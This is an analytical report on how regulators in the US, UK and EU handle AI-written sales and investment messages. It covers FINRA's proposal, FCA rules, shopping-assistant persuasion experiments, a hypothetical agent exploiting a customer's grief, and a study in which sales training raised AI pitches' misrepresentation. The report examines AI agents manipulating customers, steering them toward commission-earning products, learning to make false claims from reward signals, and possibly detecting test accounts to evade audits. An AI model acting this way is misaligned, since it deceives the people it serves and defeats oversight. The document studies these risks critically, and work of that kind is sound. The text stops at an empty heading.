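In July 2026, FINRA (2026) asked for comments in Regulatory Notice 26-14 on a plan to replace mandatory approval of retail communications with what it calls a risk-based standard. Each firm would write procedures to decide which categories of retail communication a principal must approve before use. The procedures would have to be "reasonably designed" to ensure that messages comply with the content standards. A firm that did not review everything in advance would have to train its staff, monitor how the procedures worked and keep evidence that it had carried them out.

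FINRA lists eight factors for firms to consider, and says there may be others:

1. how complex the product is, and how well the firm or the individual broker knows it;
2. the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the message;
3. whether the message recommends an investment or promotes the firm's products or services;
4. whether it promotes something offered by an affiliate or another company;
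5. whether it appears to be tailored to a specific audience or individual;
6. whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons;
7. the medium and the method of distribution;
8. any history of problems with the firm's or broker's communications.

Two of FINRA's reasons for the change concern AI. Under the current rule, the required supervision depends on how widely a message is sent and whether it recommends or promotes anything, and firms have told FINRA that this is hard to apply to AI-generated messages. An agent might send one client a neutral comment on interest rates, which needs no approval, and send the next client the same comment with a sentence about the firm's bond fund, which might need it. The speed and volume of AI output make the rule even harder to apply. Some commenters also told FINRA that requiring a person's approval fits badly with using AI to review communications.

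Social media is the other main reason. FINRA has long treated a fixed post as needing approval and a real-time exchange as exempt, but a post that other users can comment on and share has some features of each. The proposal would remove that distinction. It would also make the 25-recipient line much less important, because firms would supervise all three classes of message under similar standards. The broker with 100,000 emails would need to show that it had thought sensibly about the risk, whether the emails counted as one communication or 100,000.

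Two of the eight factors are hard to apply to an agent. An agent has no qualifications or experience in the ordinary sense, so FINRA suggests that firms may look instead at the people who supervise, validate or review the tool. FINRA also does not say whether tailoring a message should raise or lower its risk. A tailored message reaches one person, which limits the damage, but it is also more likely to persuade that person and to amount to a recommendation. A firm could therefore cite tailoring as a reason for or against reading the agent's emails.

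Firms would remain responsible for every message, whether a person or an AI system wrote it, and a principal would still have to approve research reports for retail investors before use. FINRA also asks about messages that software already writes and sends without human involvement, such as account balances, price alerts and trade confirmations. Firms find these difficult to supervise and archive, but they are mostly factual, so they carry much less risk than a sales email.

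### What FINRA's filing data show

The notice reports on 177,399 retail communications that firms had to file with FINRA's staff from 2023 through 2025. Firms filed 4,501 of them before first use and 172,898 afterwards. The staff found 24% of those filed before use and 10% of those filed afterwards noncompliant, a term that covers technical faults as well as misleading content.

The difference between the two rates comes mostly from new firms, whose compulsory first-year filings must reach FINRA before use. Of the 1,295 first-year filings, 889 (69%) were noncompliant. Excluding first-year filings, the noncompliance rate for filings made before use falls to about 6%.

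A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it. The staff found fault with some 17,000 of the communications filed after use, and all of these should already have passed the human check that FINRA proposes to relax. This is probably the best argument for the proposal, though FINRA doesn't make it. If one in ten approved mass emails is faulty and each goes to 100,000 people, a campaign delivers a faulty email to 10,000 people on average. An agent with an error rate just under 1% would send faulty emails to fewer than 1,000 people.

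That comparison is too favorable to the agent, though. Many of the faults in the filings may be minor, and most of the filings concern investment funds, which have detailed rules of their own. Nobody has shown that agents writing about investments have an error rate near 1%. The data also leave out the drafts that principals rejected, where most of the benefit of approval would appear. FINRA could have compared the filings with correspondence, which firms already send without approval, but the notice gives no fault rate for correspondence.

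The figures for new firms may be the most useful for thinking about agents. A firm new to writing to the public under Rule 2210 fails to comply more often than not, so FINRA reviews its material in advance for a year. The proposal would start that year with the firm's first filing, because about 60% of first-year filers had waited at least 91 business days to file, which used up part of their review year. A firm could treat a new agent the same way, requiring a principal to approve everything the agent writes for a trial period that starts with its first message to a client. The proposal would permit such a trial period but not require one.

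### Supporters and objections

Sean Mannello, a senior principal who supervises advertising, wrote to FINRA in support. He pointed to the growing volume of digital communications and of content that people create with the help of technology. He argued that retail communications vary in regulatory risk and that firms should be able to spend their reviewers' time where it protects investors most. His support carries some weight because approving advertisements is his job.

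The International Council for Derivative Trading (ICFDT), which issues professional credentials, also supports replacing mandatory approval. Its letter addresses only the second factor, the qualifications of whoever prepared a message. The council discloses that it would benefit from a rule that gave weight to credentials, and says it framed its argument not to depend on any particular credential.

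The main objection is that each firm would decide which of its own sales messages a principal reads. Firms profit from sales and have to pay principals to read messages, so they have a reason to put as many messages as they can in the low-risk category. FINRA accepts that the change "may reduce oversight of some communications" but expects no material loss of protection, because the content standards stay the same and firms remain responsible. Those standards would protect investors only to the extent that someone finds the violations. FINRA reviewed about 177,000 filings in three years, and the agent in the example writes more than half that many messages in a single campaign.

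Prior approval also means that someone reads a message before it reaches a client. Without it, the firm might not read the message until the client complains. A client who bought the bond fund because of a false statement might get compensation, but would first have to realize that the statement was false.

One content standard has changed since FINRA published the notice. In October 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that must approve FINRA's rules, approved a separate amendment to Rule 2210 that will let brokers show clients targeted returns, according to Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*. PIABA, a group of lawyers who represent investors, had opposed the amendment in a letter that cites a longstanding industry view that projections of future returns are inherently misleading in most circumstances.

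PIABA's letter is not about AI or Notice 26-14, but the two changes could combine badly. An agent that knows a client's savings, age and retirement goals could write a projection for that client alone, and under the July proposal the firm might decide that nobody has to read it first. A careful firm would still require advance approval for projections, since performance data is one of the eight factors.

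FINRA took comments on Notice 26-14 until 11 September 2026 and appeared to have taken no further step by early December. The proposal would have to go to the SEC next. The amendment on projections took about eight months from filing to approval, so the requirement for human approval of messages will probably remain in force well into 2027.

### The UK: who may promote, and how customers fare

UK law uses the word "approval" differently for investment promotions. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business may not invite or induce people to invest unless the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, has authorized it or an authorized firm has approved the content. An authorized broker may send its own promotions without this approval, as long as they are fair, clear and not misleading, and the Act does not require a named supervisor to sign each one.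 Whether messages count as one communication or 100,000 separate letters would therefore matter much less to a British broker.

An authorized firm can approve an unauthorized software company's advertisement or email, but FCA rules prevent the firm from approving a promotion that will take place in a telephone call, a personal visit or "other interactive dialogue". A live chat in which an agent discusses investments looks a lot like an interactive dialogue. If it counts as one, the company would need its own authorization, or a legal exemption, before its agent could promote an investment in conversation.

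The FCA focuses mainly on results. Its Consumer Duty, which took effect in 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. They must also give customers information they can understand and, where appropriate, test whether they understand it. A broker could satisfy Rule 2210 by having a principal read an accurate but baffling email, but under the Consumer Duty the firm would also have to consider whether clients understood it.

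A firm can measure the outcomes of its messages even when there are too many for anyone to read. Suppose the broker sends the agent's emails to 90,000 clients and a plain, approved letter to 10,000 others chosen at random. In the first group, 5,400 people buy the bond fund, and 1,080 of them (20%) pull out within three months and pay a charge. In the second group, 200 people buy and 10 of them (5%) pull out. The firm can then tell that the agent's emails are attracting buyers whom the fund does not suit, even if every sentence in them is true. Measuring outcomes would therefore answer part of the objection that rules about truth miss much of what makes persuasion work.

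The drawback is that, in the same example, 1,080 people have already paid the charge. Investment results are also a noisy signal. If the bond fund happens to do well, clients who bought it because of a false statement will make money and have no reason to complain.

The FCA has repeatedly declined to write special rules for AI. It says on its page about its approach that it will rely on existing frameworks, which it believes mitigate many of the risks. According to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), FCA official Jessica Rusu said in December 2025 that the regulator would hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing by AI agents through the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime. The senior managers regime makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a firm's business.

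The Mills Review, which the FCA launched in January 2026 to examine AI in retail financial services, left both frameworks in place when it reported in July. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) listed financial promotions and accountability among the issues that agents raise. Firms still complained that they could not tell how general rules applied to new uses of AI, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which reproduces a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The FCA responded on 19 October with *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices drawn from its supervision and its testing schemes. Latham & Watkins expects more scrutiny and advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples.

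On 24 November, the FCA followed with a page specifically about agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether they built the system or bought it. Firms have to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, the risks it creates and the controls that can manage those risks in real time and under stress.

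The FCA warns technology companies that calling themselves technology providers does not remove the need for authorization. Activities that may require it include financial promotions and financial advice. The FCA also wants AI providers to give clear disclaimers, backed by safeguards, about the limits of the financial information their models produce.

General-purpose assistants may still fall outside these rules. The law firm TLT notes that they can shape what a consumer understands, narrow the options or recommend a course of action outside any regulated relationship, while a bank that does the same has duties about communications, advice and promotions. The FCA planned to review the boundary of regulation within three to six months of the Mills Review, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

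A&O Shearman's *UK FOS response to FCA on the long-term impact of AI* reports that the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' disputes with UK financial firms, asked the FCA to set clear expectations for cases where no human takes part, such as when a customer's AI agent deals directly with a firm's chatbot. These expectations would cover record-keeping, escalation and disputes. Without a record of what the two systems exchanged, an ombudsman would have little to base a decision on.

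### Can supervising the system replace reading the message?

FINRA and the FCA are both moving toward supervising the system that writes the messages. But in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, warns that AI agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. He also lists the risk that a badly designed reward leads an agent to optimize for something that harms investors. An agent that the broker rewards for selling the bond fund might drift toward overstating the fund's safety, especially to the clients on whom that worked best.

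Software can do some of the reading. FINRA says that generative AI tools can be part of a firm's supervisory system if the firm vets, tests and monitors them. Suppose a second model screens all 100,000 emails before they go out, and 1,000 of them are faulty. If it catches 65% of the faulty emails, as the ASA's model did in its trial on alcohol advertisements, and wrongly flags 4% of the good ones, it will flag about 4,600. A principal could read those in about 230 hours, less than a twentieth of the time needed to read everything. But 350 faulty emails would still go out, and the share missed might be higher if the two models came from the same developer and tended to miss the same faults.

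The firm can do better by limiting what the agent may write, as an advertiser could with a closed list of claims. If the agent may only choose and arrange paragraphs that a principal has already approved, the principal reads perhaps 50 paragraphs instead of 100,000 emails. The firm can also use software to check that every email includes the paragraph about risk. The drawback is that the emails become less personal, and personalization is much of the reason for using an agent.

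Approval also makes someone responsible for each message. FINRA can ask the principal who signed an advertisement why they thought it was fair and balanced. A firm that relies on procedures instead can show that it tested the agent and sampled its messages, and still have nobody who can explain a particular sentence. The firm remains liable for the sentence, and in the UK a senior manager may have to answer for the controls. This is probably enough for a regulator that wants to punish careless supervision. It does less for the client, and securities fraud becomes harder to prove because it depends on someone's state of mind.

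For outgoing email, supervising the system could work almost as well as reading each message if the firm holds each batch before sending it, screens every message, samples the riskiest groups and limits the agent to approved claims. Notice 26-14 would let a firm do much less and still argue that its procedures were reasonably designed. FINRA could close much of this gap by requiring advance approval of any AI-written message that recommends a particular investment, unless a principal has already approved the claims in it.

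Live conversation is harder to supervise because nobody can hold an answer for approval while the client waits. Besides testing the agent beforehand, the firm's best protection is to restrict the subjects the agent may discuss and pass any question about whether to buy a particular investment to a human broker.

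## When every buyer hears a different pitch: experiments with AI shopping assistants

An AI shopping assistant can also adapt its pitch to each customer. During the conversation, it learns what the customer wants and can afford, and sometimes what they fear, and it can use this to steer them toward the product that earns the seller the most. Customers see only their own conversations, so they can't tell whether the assistant treated others differently.

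### The bookshop experiment

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how much an AI assistant can influence what shoppers choose. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average. Participants believed they would receive the book they chose. The researchers designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored without telling participants.

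Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. One version was an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each results page. In the other four, the participant chatted with one of five leading AI models, which searched the catalogue and recommended books.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
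| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. The chat format alone made little difference, and the gap between the first two versions could be due to chance. The share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the models were told to persuade, and all five models were about equally persuasive.

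After shopping, participants reported whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The accuracy score is the share of those books that had a sponsor. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. When the model tried to persuade without labels, only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias, though those who did were usually right about which books it favoured.

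Disclosure helped people notice the promotion but barely changed what they chose. The 5.7-point drop was not statistically significant. The researchers had designed the study to detect differences of about ten points, and they ran the labelled version about three weeks after the unlabelled one, so they may have missed a modest benefit. Even so, more than half of the participants ignored both a warning and a label. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the label but did not connect it to the assistant's arguments.

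That result is awkward for the codes, because disclosure is their usual remedy for hidden advertising. A shop that secretly promoted paid-for books in this way would probably already break the rules in the US, the UK and the EU. Adding the warning and the labels would greatly reduce its legal risk while keeping most of the promotion's effect.

The models relied little on lying. The researchers classified the tactics in the transcripts and found outright fabrication only about 3 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others. The models praised the sponsored books lavishly and, 65 points more often, tied them to the tastes the reader had mentioned. They also attached caveats to the other books and described them briefly and flatly. Playing down the alternatives was more strongly correlated with a sponsored choice than anything the models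 did to promote the sponsored book. Because the models picked their own tactics as each chat developed, this correlation doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices.

A rule against false claims would catch little of this bias. A caveat about a novel's slow opening may be fair, and the bias appears only when someone compares the caveat with the glowing description of the sponsored book beside it.

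It is less clear how much participants valued the books they chose. Each could swap the book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models created real conviction, but it can't have been very strong, since most people in every version preferred a dollar to the book they had just picked. When the researchers revealed which books had sponsors and offered the swap again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion versions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It hardly moved among people who had used the search engine.

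People may be harder to steer when they are spending their own money on something expensive. The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up online, though real shoppers can. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, and a real seller might do better by promoting whatever was most likely to appeal to each person.

### Testing a travel agent on simulated customers

A company can't tell from its sales figures whether its assistant steers people in this way, because bookings rise whether the assistant finds customers better trips or talks them into worse ones. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes a four-step test for travel agents that earn different commissions on different hotels and airlines. The test involves no human buyers.

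1. An AI travel agent, under instructions to maximize commission, writes a message recommending a package to a simulated traveller.
2. A second AI model plays the traveller. It reads the message and scores how well the package seems to fit, how trustworthy the message seems, how risky the trip looks and how urgent the decision feels.
3. A fixed formula turns the scores into a decision to accept or reject.
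4. The second model reads a bare statement of the same package's price, commission and extras, and the formula decides again. The traveller and the package have not changed, so any difference comes from the message.

The formula accepts a package if its value to the traveller minus its price, plus an adjustment for the message, reaches a minimum margin. The adjustment is the traveller's budget multiplied by (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency), and it cannot exceed 5% of the budget in either direction.

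Suppose a traveller has a budget of $1,000, values a package at $25 more than its price and wants a margin of at least $40. The sales message scores 0.5 for fit, 0.4 for trust, 0.2 for risk and 0.3 for urgency. The adjustment is $15 + $6 − $5 + $3 = $19, which raises the margin to $44, so the traveller accepts. If the bare statement has the same trust and risk scores but scores zero for fit and urgency, the adjustment is only $1. The margin is then $26, and the traveller rejects the package.

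Liu ran 143 such pairs. With one model as the traveller, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points, a net gain of 11 bookings. With another model the gain was 3.50 points, or five bookings, which was too few to rule out chance. In a larger run of 270 pairs with that model, acceptance rose by 2.96 points, which was statistically significant.

Liu suggests that a company could report the first result as "7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations per 100 paired traveler sessions". That figure would overstate the problem, because Liu tested only borderline cases in which a message could tip the decision. The weights in the formula are also assumptions, and Liu does not claim that real customers would respond the same way. The study is useful for its method, which holds the customer and the product fixed while changing the words.

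### How much of the effect comes from tailoring

The bookshop experiment can't separate the effect of tailoring from that of other kinds of persuasion, because the researchers never had the models try to persuade people without tailoring. The best evidence on tailoring comes from politics.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate social and political questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it. GPT-4 without the information was not clearly more persuasive than a human, and the information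 did not make human opponents more persuasive.

The original article also reported that personalized GPT-4 significantly outperformed plain GPT-4, the comparison that isolates tailoring, but this was a calculation error. According to Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, the odds were 48.7% higher with personal information, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so the tailoring may have helped a great deal or not at all.

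A much larger study suggests that personalization has a small effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. They tested three ways of personalizing the conversation, including adding participants' explanations of their views to the model's instructions and training models on personal data. A typical conversation moved opinions by about nine points on a 100-point scale. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

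Instructing the models to use facts and evidence worked much better. It raised the average effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points, but it made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under others. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive settings, the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. That is six to seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation. The false claims were probably a by-product, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

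This is fairly good news for the content standards. If AI models persuade mainly by making many factual claims, a rule against misleading claims targets the right behavior, though a regulator would have a lot of claims to check.

Research on political persuasion may be a poor guide to shopping, however. It is hard to tell from someone's age and party which argument on rail fares will persuade them, but a shopper who mentions bad knees has told the assistant what to talk about. Evidence from outside politics is limited and mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of charity appeals. Personalized messages raised more money than generic ones in only one of them, and messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly tested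 personalization.

The averages also don't rule out a serious problem. A tactic that has no effect on 99 customers but overwhelms the hundredth would barely change the average in a study of this kind.

### A true sentence and one person's fear

Suppose an online shop sells a £15 smoke alarm and a £240 connected system with a £12 monthly subscription. The system's main advantage is that it alerts the owner's phone when nobody is at home. The shop's AI agent explains this to most customers, and some of them sensibly buy the system.

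One customer, who lives alone in a one-room flat, mentions while asking about delivery that her sister died in a house fire. The agent replies that an ordinary alarm only works if somebody hears it, and that nobody heard her sister's. She buys the connected system and the subscription. The £15 alarm, three metres from her bed, would have woken her just as well.

Everything the agent wrote was true. Its second sentence would mean nothing to most people, because they have no such sister. The average consumer test works well when many people see the same message, because a court can ask how a typical reader would understand it. This message had only one reader, and it worked because of something that sets her apart from a typical reader.

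A court in the UK, the EU or the US could still find the reply misleading as a whole because it didn't mention that the cheap alarm was good enough. But sellers don't generally have to tell customers that a cheaper product would do, and the real objection is to how the agent used her grief.

### Vulnerable groups and groups of one

UK and EU courts can replace the typical consumer with an average member of a group that the trader targeted or should have known was vulnerable. The current EU directive requires a vulnerable group to be "clearly identifiable" and, unlike the UK's 2024 Act, does not list people's circumstances as a source of vulnerability.

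These rules suit a funeral company that advertises to the recently bereaved. The alarm shop never set out to sell to people who had lost relatives in fires; its agent picked up on a remark by one customer. A court could define the group narrowly enough to fit her, but the narrower the group, the more its average member resembles her.

In its 2021 guidance on the directive, the European Commission explained that a court may judge a highly personalized practice from the viewpoint of the single person who received it. This would solve much of the problem, but the guidance doesn't bind the courts.

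The ban on aggressive practices fits these facts more closely. Under the EU directive, one sign of undue influence is a trader exploiting a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. But the trader must be aware of the misfortune, and here only the shop's software had read the remark. The pressure must also be such that it would significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, so the test again relies on an imagined typical person.

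In the US, the FTC could call the practice unfair, but it would have to show substantial injury. A small loss to each of many people can qualify, so the FTC would need evidence that the agent did this often. A British bank whose agent behaved this way would also be accountable under the Consumer Duty, which does not cover a shop selling smoke alarms.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act contains a ban written with this kind of system in mind. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if several conditions hold together:

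- The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, someone else or a group of people.

A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

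The bans avoid one weakness of consumer law because they concern the person whose behaviour the system distorted. They also do not require intent to harm. The main obstacle is the threshold of significant harm. A £240 purchase probably falls short of it, and a $7 book certainly does. Bereavement is also not clearly a social or economic situation.

A regulator might add up the losses of many customers. The first ban mentions harm to groups, and scale and cumulative effects are relevant under the Commission's guidelines. But under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, including in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law, so a seller would say that its agent only did what good salespeople do. The ban would fit better if an agent talked a frightened pensioner into moving their life savings.

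### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the directive on unfair practices and apply directly in every member state. The Commission acknowledges in the proposal that the existing framework predates the personalization of online markets. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law enters into force.

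The most relevant changes, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets them out, are these:

- The test for vulnerability would mention disability, age, credulity and "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".
- Traders could not design or run online interfaces in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour.
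- Traders could not use profiling to target advertisements at people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, or base the targeting on sensitive data such as health or religion.
- Traders could not use profiling to set personalized prices in a way that is reasonably likely to cause harm, if they know with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable.

A breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as unfair, so an enforcer would not have to show what the average consumer would have done. In some cross-border cases, the Commission itself could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

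In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the new wording on vulnerability because it recognizes that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. The new wording gives the woman with the smoke alarm a better case. But many of the weaknesses an agent can detect, such as loneliness or worry about money, may not be grave enough to impair someone's judgment.

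The rule on interfaces may be more useful, if a court accepts that a chatbot's replies are part of how a trader operates its interface. The rule on targeted advertising would probably not help her, because her sister's death is not legally sensitive data, although a remark about her own anxiety might be. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission had favoured a wider ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities in its impact assessment, but the article on advertising does not include one.

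Consumer advocates had wanted more. In its checklist *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, BEUC (2026), the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organizations, asked lawmakers to redefine the average consumer to reflect that everyone is potentially vulnerable online. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research group in Amsterdam, proposed treating the exploitation of "digital vulnerability" as a breach of a trader's professional duties. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues on behalf of a digital rights network that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users.

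The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a data-policy think tank, had warned in May against rules based on categories of vulnerability such as age or health. It argued that such rules would overlap with the EU's data protection law and its Digital Services Act, which already restrict the use of sensitive data. The objection has some force for advertisements targeted by health status, but much less for a remark about a sister, which those restrictions do not cover.

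### Regulating the objective instead of the message

In the bookshop, the chat that placed sponsored books first and the chat that persuaded people to choose them differed only in the instructions the researchers gave the model. A regulator could therefore ignore the messages and examine what the seller told its system to pursue. The SEC tried this in July 2023, when it voted 3–2 to propose a rule on how brokers and investment advisers use predictive data analytics.

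The rule would have required a firm to identify any technology it used with investors that predicted, guided or optimized for investment-related behaviour. The firm would then have had to determine whether the technology took the firm's own interests into account and, if it did, whether this put those interests ahead of the investor's. If so, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect, and telling investors about it would not have been enough.

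Suppose a trading app tests notifications and keeps whichever version produces the most trades. The app earns money from each trade, and frequent trading tends to cost customers money. The notifications may all be accurate and may not recommend any particular share. They would then comply with the content standard, but under the proposed rule the firm would have had to change what the software optimizes for.

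Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, argued that such systems could put the firm's interests first with a very large number of customers at once. The SEC doubted that disclosure would protect people from technology so complex and quick to adapt. Regulation Best Interest applies only to recommendations, so it would not cover many of these prompts.

The two dissenting commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected that the rule singled out technology when the law should treat all tools alike. The rule's definition of technology was broad enough to include some spreadsheets. Brokerage and fund companies added that existing duties already covered conflicts of interest, and that firms would abandon useful tools because they could not afford to examine every one. The critics also defended disclosure, on which much of American securities law relies.

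The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, and said any future action would start with a new proposal. The objection to the definition was strong, but a narrower rule could have met it, for instance by covering only systems that adapt messages to individuals and aim to increase the firm's revenue. The bookshop experiment came too late for the debate, but it weakens the case for relying on disclosure. Salvi and colleagues suggest that regulators consider separating recommendation from commercial aims, auditing the instructions companies give their models, and restricting the tactics shopping agents may use.

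Auditing instructions also has a limit, because a seller can tell its agent to be helpful and honest and then train it to maximise sales. Automated advertising campaigns are similarly optimised when they favour the version that gets the most clicks. The agent's written instructions would look harmless, and only its behaviour would reveal the objective.

### What logs and test accounts could show

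People who receive a misleading leaflet can compare it with a neighbour's, and a competitor can read it and complain, but a shopper who talks to an agent has nothing to compare the conversation with. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, an article about medical information, similarly explains that a conversation set up privately for each user is harder to inspect than the order of search results. EU and UK data protection law lets the woman with the smoke alarm ask the shop for a copy of her own chat, but she has no right to see anyone else's.

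Complete logs would allow the comparison. The shop would have to keep the text of each conversation, the agent's instructions at the time, the information the agent had about the customer, the commission or margin on each product, and what the customer bought. The AI Act requires automatic logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, and ordinary shopping assistants are not among them.

Suppose a regulator obtains the logs of 50,000 chats, and 1,000 of the customers mentioned a death in the family. The agent recommended the £240 system to 40% of them and to 15% of everyone else. The gap is suspicious but doesn't prove wrongdoing, because bereaved customers may have asked more often about the features that only the expensive system has.

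Test accounts can distinguish between the two explanations. An investigator opens pairs of accounts that ask the same questions in the same words, except that one account in each pair mentions a sister who died in a fire. Housing investigators have long used a similar method to detect discrimination, sending matched applicants to the same landlord. If the two rates were 15% and 40%, about 50 chats of each kind would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. If they were 15% and 18%, it would take about 2,400 of each. Investigators could run that many because software can hold the test conversations too.

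The same method could check a shop's commercial motives. An investigator with the shop's cooperation, or the legal power to demand it, could replay the same customer with the commissions switched off, as Liu replayed each traveller with a plain message. But a "neutral" message may still influence the customer. In some of Liu's settings, one of the simulated travellers accepted every package after seeing only the bare statement.

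A test account has no purchase history, so an agent that relies on years of purchases may treat it like a new customer. Investigators could ask volunteers to donate their real conversations, but volunteers are rarely typical customers. A dishonest seller might also learn to recognize test accounts and have its agent behave well toward them, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Logs would help expose this by showing that the agent treated real customers differently from testers.

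The logs also have a serious drawback, because they would hold what customers confided about their health, their debts and the people they have lost, the same information that lets an agent exploit them. A regulator that requires these logs would need to limit how long shops keep them and forbid using them to train the sales agent.

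## When nobody intended the false claim: AI sales agents and securities fraud

A dishonest firm can train its sales agent to exploit customers, but an honest firm can also end up with a deceptive agent, because a model that learns from what sells may learn to make things up. Most conduct codes cover the resulting false claims whether or not anyone intended them. The main US rule against securities fraud is narrower because it requires scienter, a guilty state of mind.

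### Training a model on what customers choose

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how a sales goal affects a model's honesty. They trained two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, to sell electronics listed on Amazon.

1. The model reads a product description and writes two one-paragraph pitches. Its instructions are to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".
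2. Twenty simulated customers read both pitches and choose a product. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini plays each of them from a short biography. One of the biographies is Dorothy's, from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. The researchers train the model on the pitch that most customers preferred and discard the other.
4. The trained model competes against its untrained version on 1,024 products it has not seen.

In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the customers would think of each pitch.

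This procedure can favour lies even though it doesn't reward lying as such. Suppose 2% of a model's pitches contain a false claim, and a false pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. About 2.4% of the winning pitches will then be false. If the retrained model copies that share and the company repeats the cycle ten times, the figure reaches about 11%, although nobody in the company has chosen a false claim.

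El and Zou ran only one cycle, and the effect they found was small. They report a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. The version trained only on winning pitches won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained model, and its misrepresentation rate rose from 2.28% to 2.41%. The version also trained on customers' thoughts won 55.9%, and its misrepresentation rate rose to 2.60%. The 14% rise is about three extra misleading pitches per thousand.

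Even that difference is shaky. A second model, GPT-4o, checked each set of pitches for misrepresentation three times. In two of the checks it flagged exactly the same share of the trained and untrained models' pitches, so the whole difference comes from the other check.

The evidence is better for a second set of simulated customers, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. With them, Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58% after training, and it was higher for the trained model in every check. Misrepresentation also rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience. The link to sales is less consistent. With the first audience, Qwen sold almost no better after training, but its misrepresentation rate rose by 40% to 57%.

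One product was a case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model's pitch did not mention the case's material. One trained version advertised "high-quality materials" and the other "soft and flexible silicone", which appears nowhere in the product description. The case may well be silicone, but the seller would still have a problem under the FTC's substantiation rule because the model had no evidence for the claim when it wrote it.

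The models did all this despite being told to stay truthful. El and Zou fairly conclude that such instructions are fragile. But they did not train a model without the instruction, so the experiment can't show how much worse the pitches would have been.

### Lies in a simulated business

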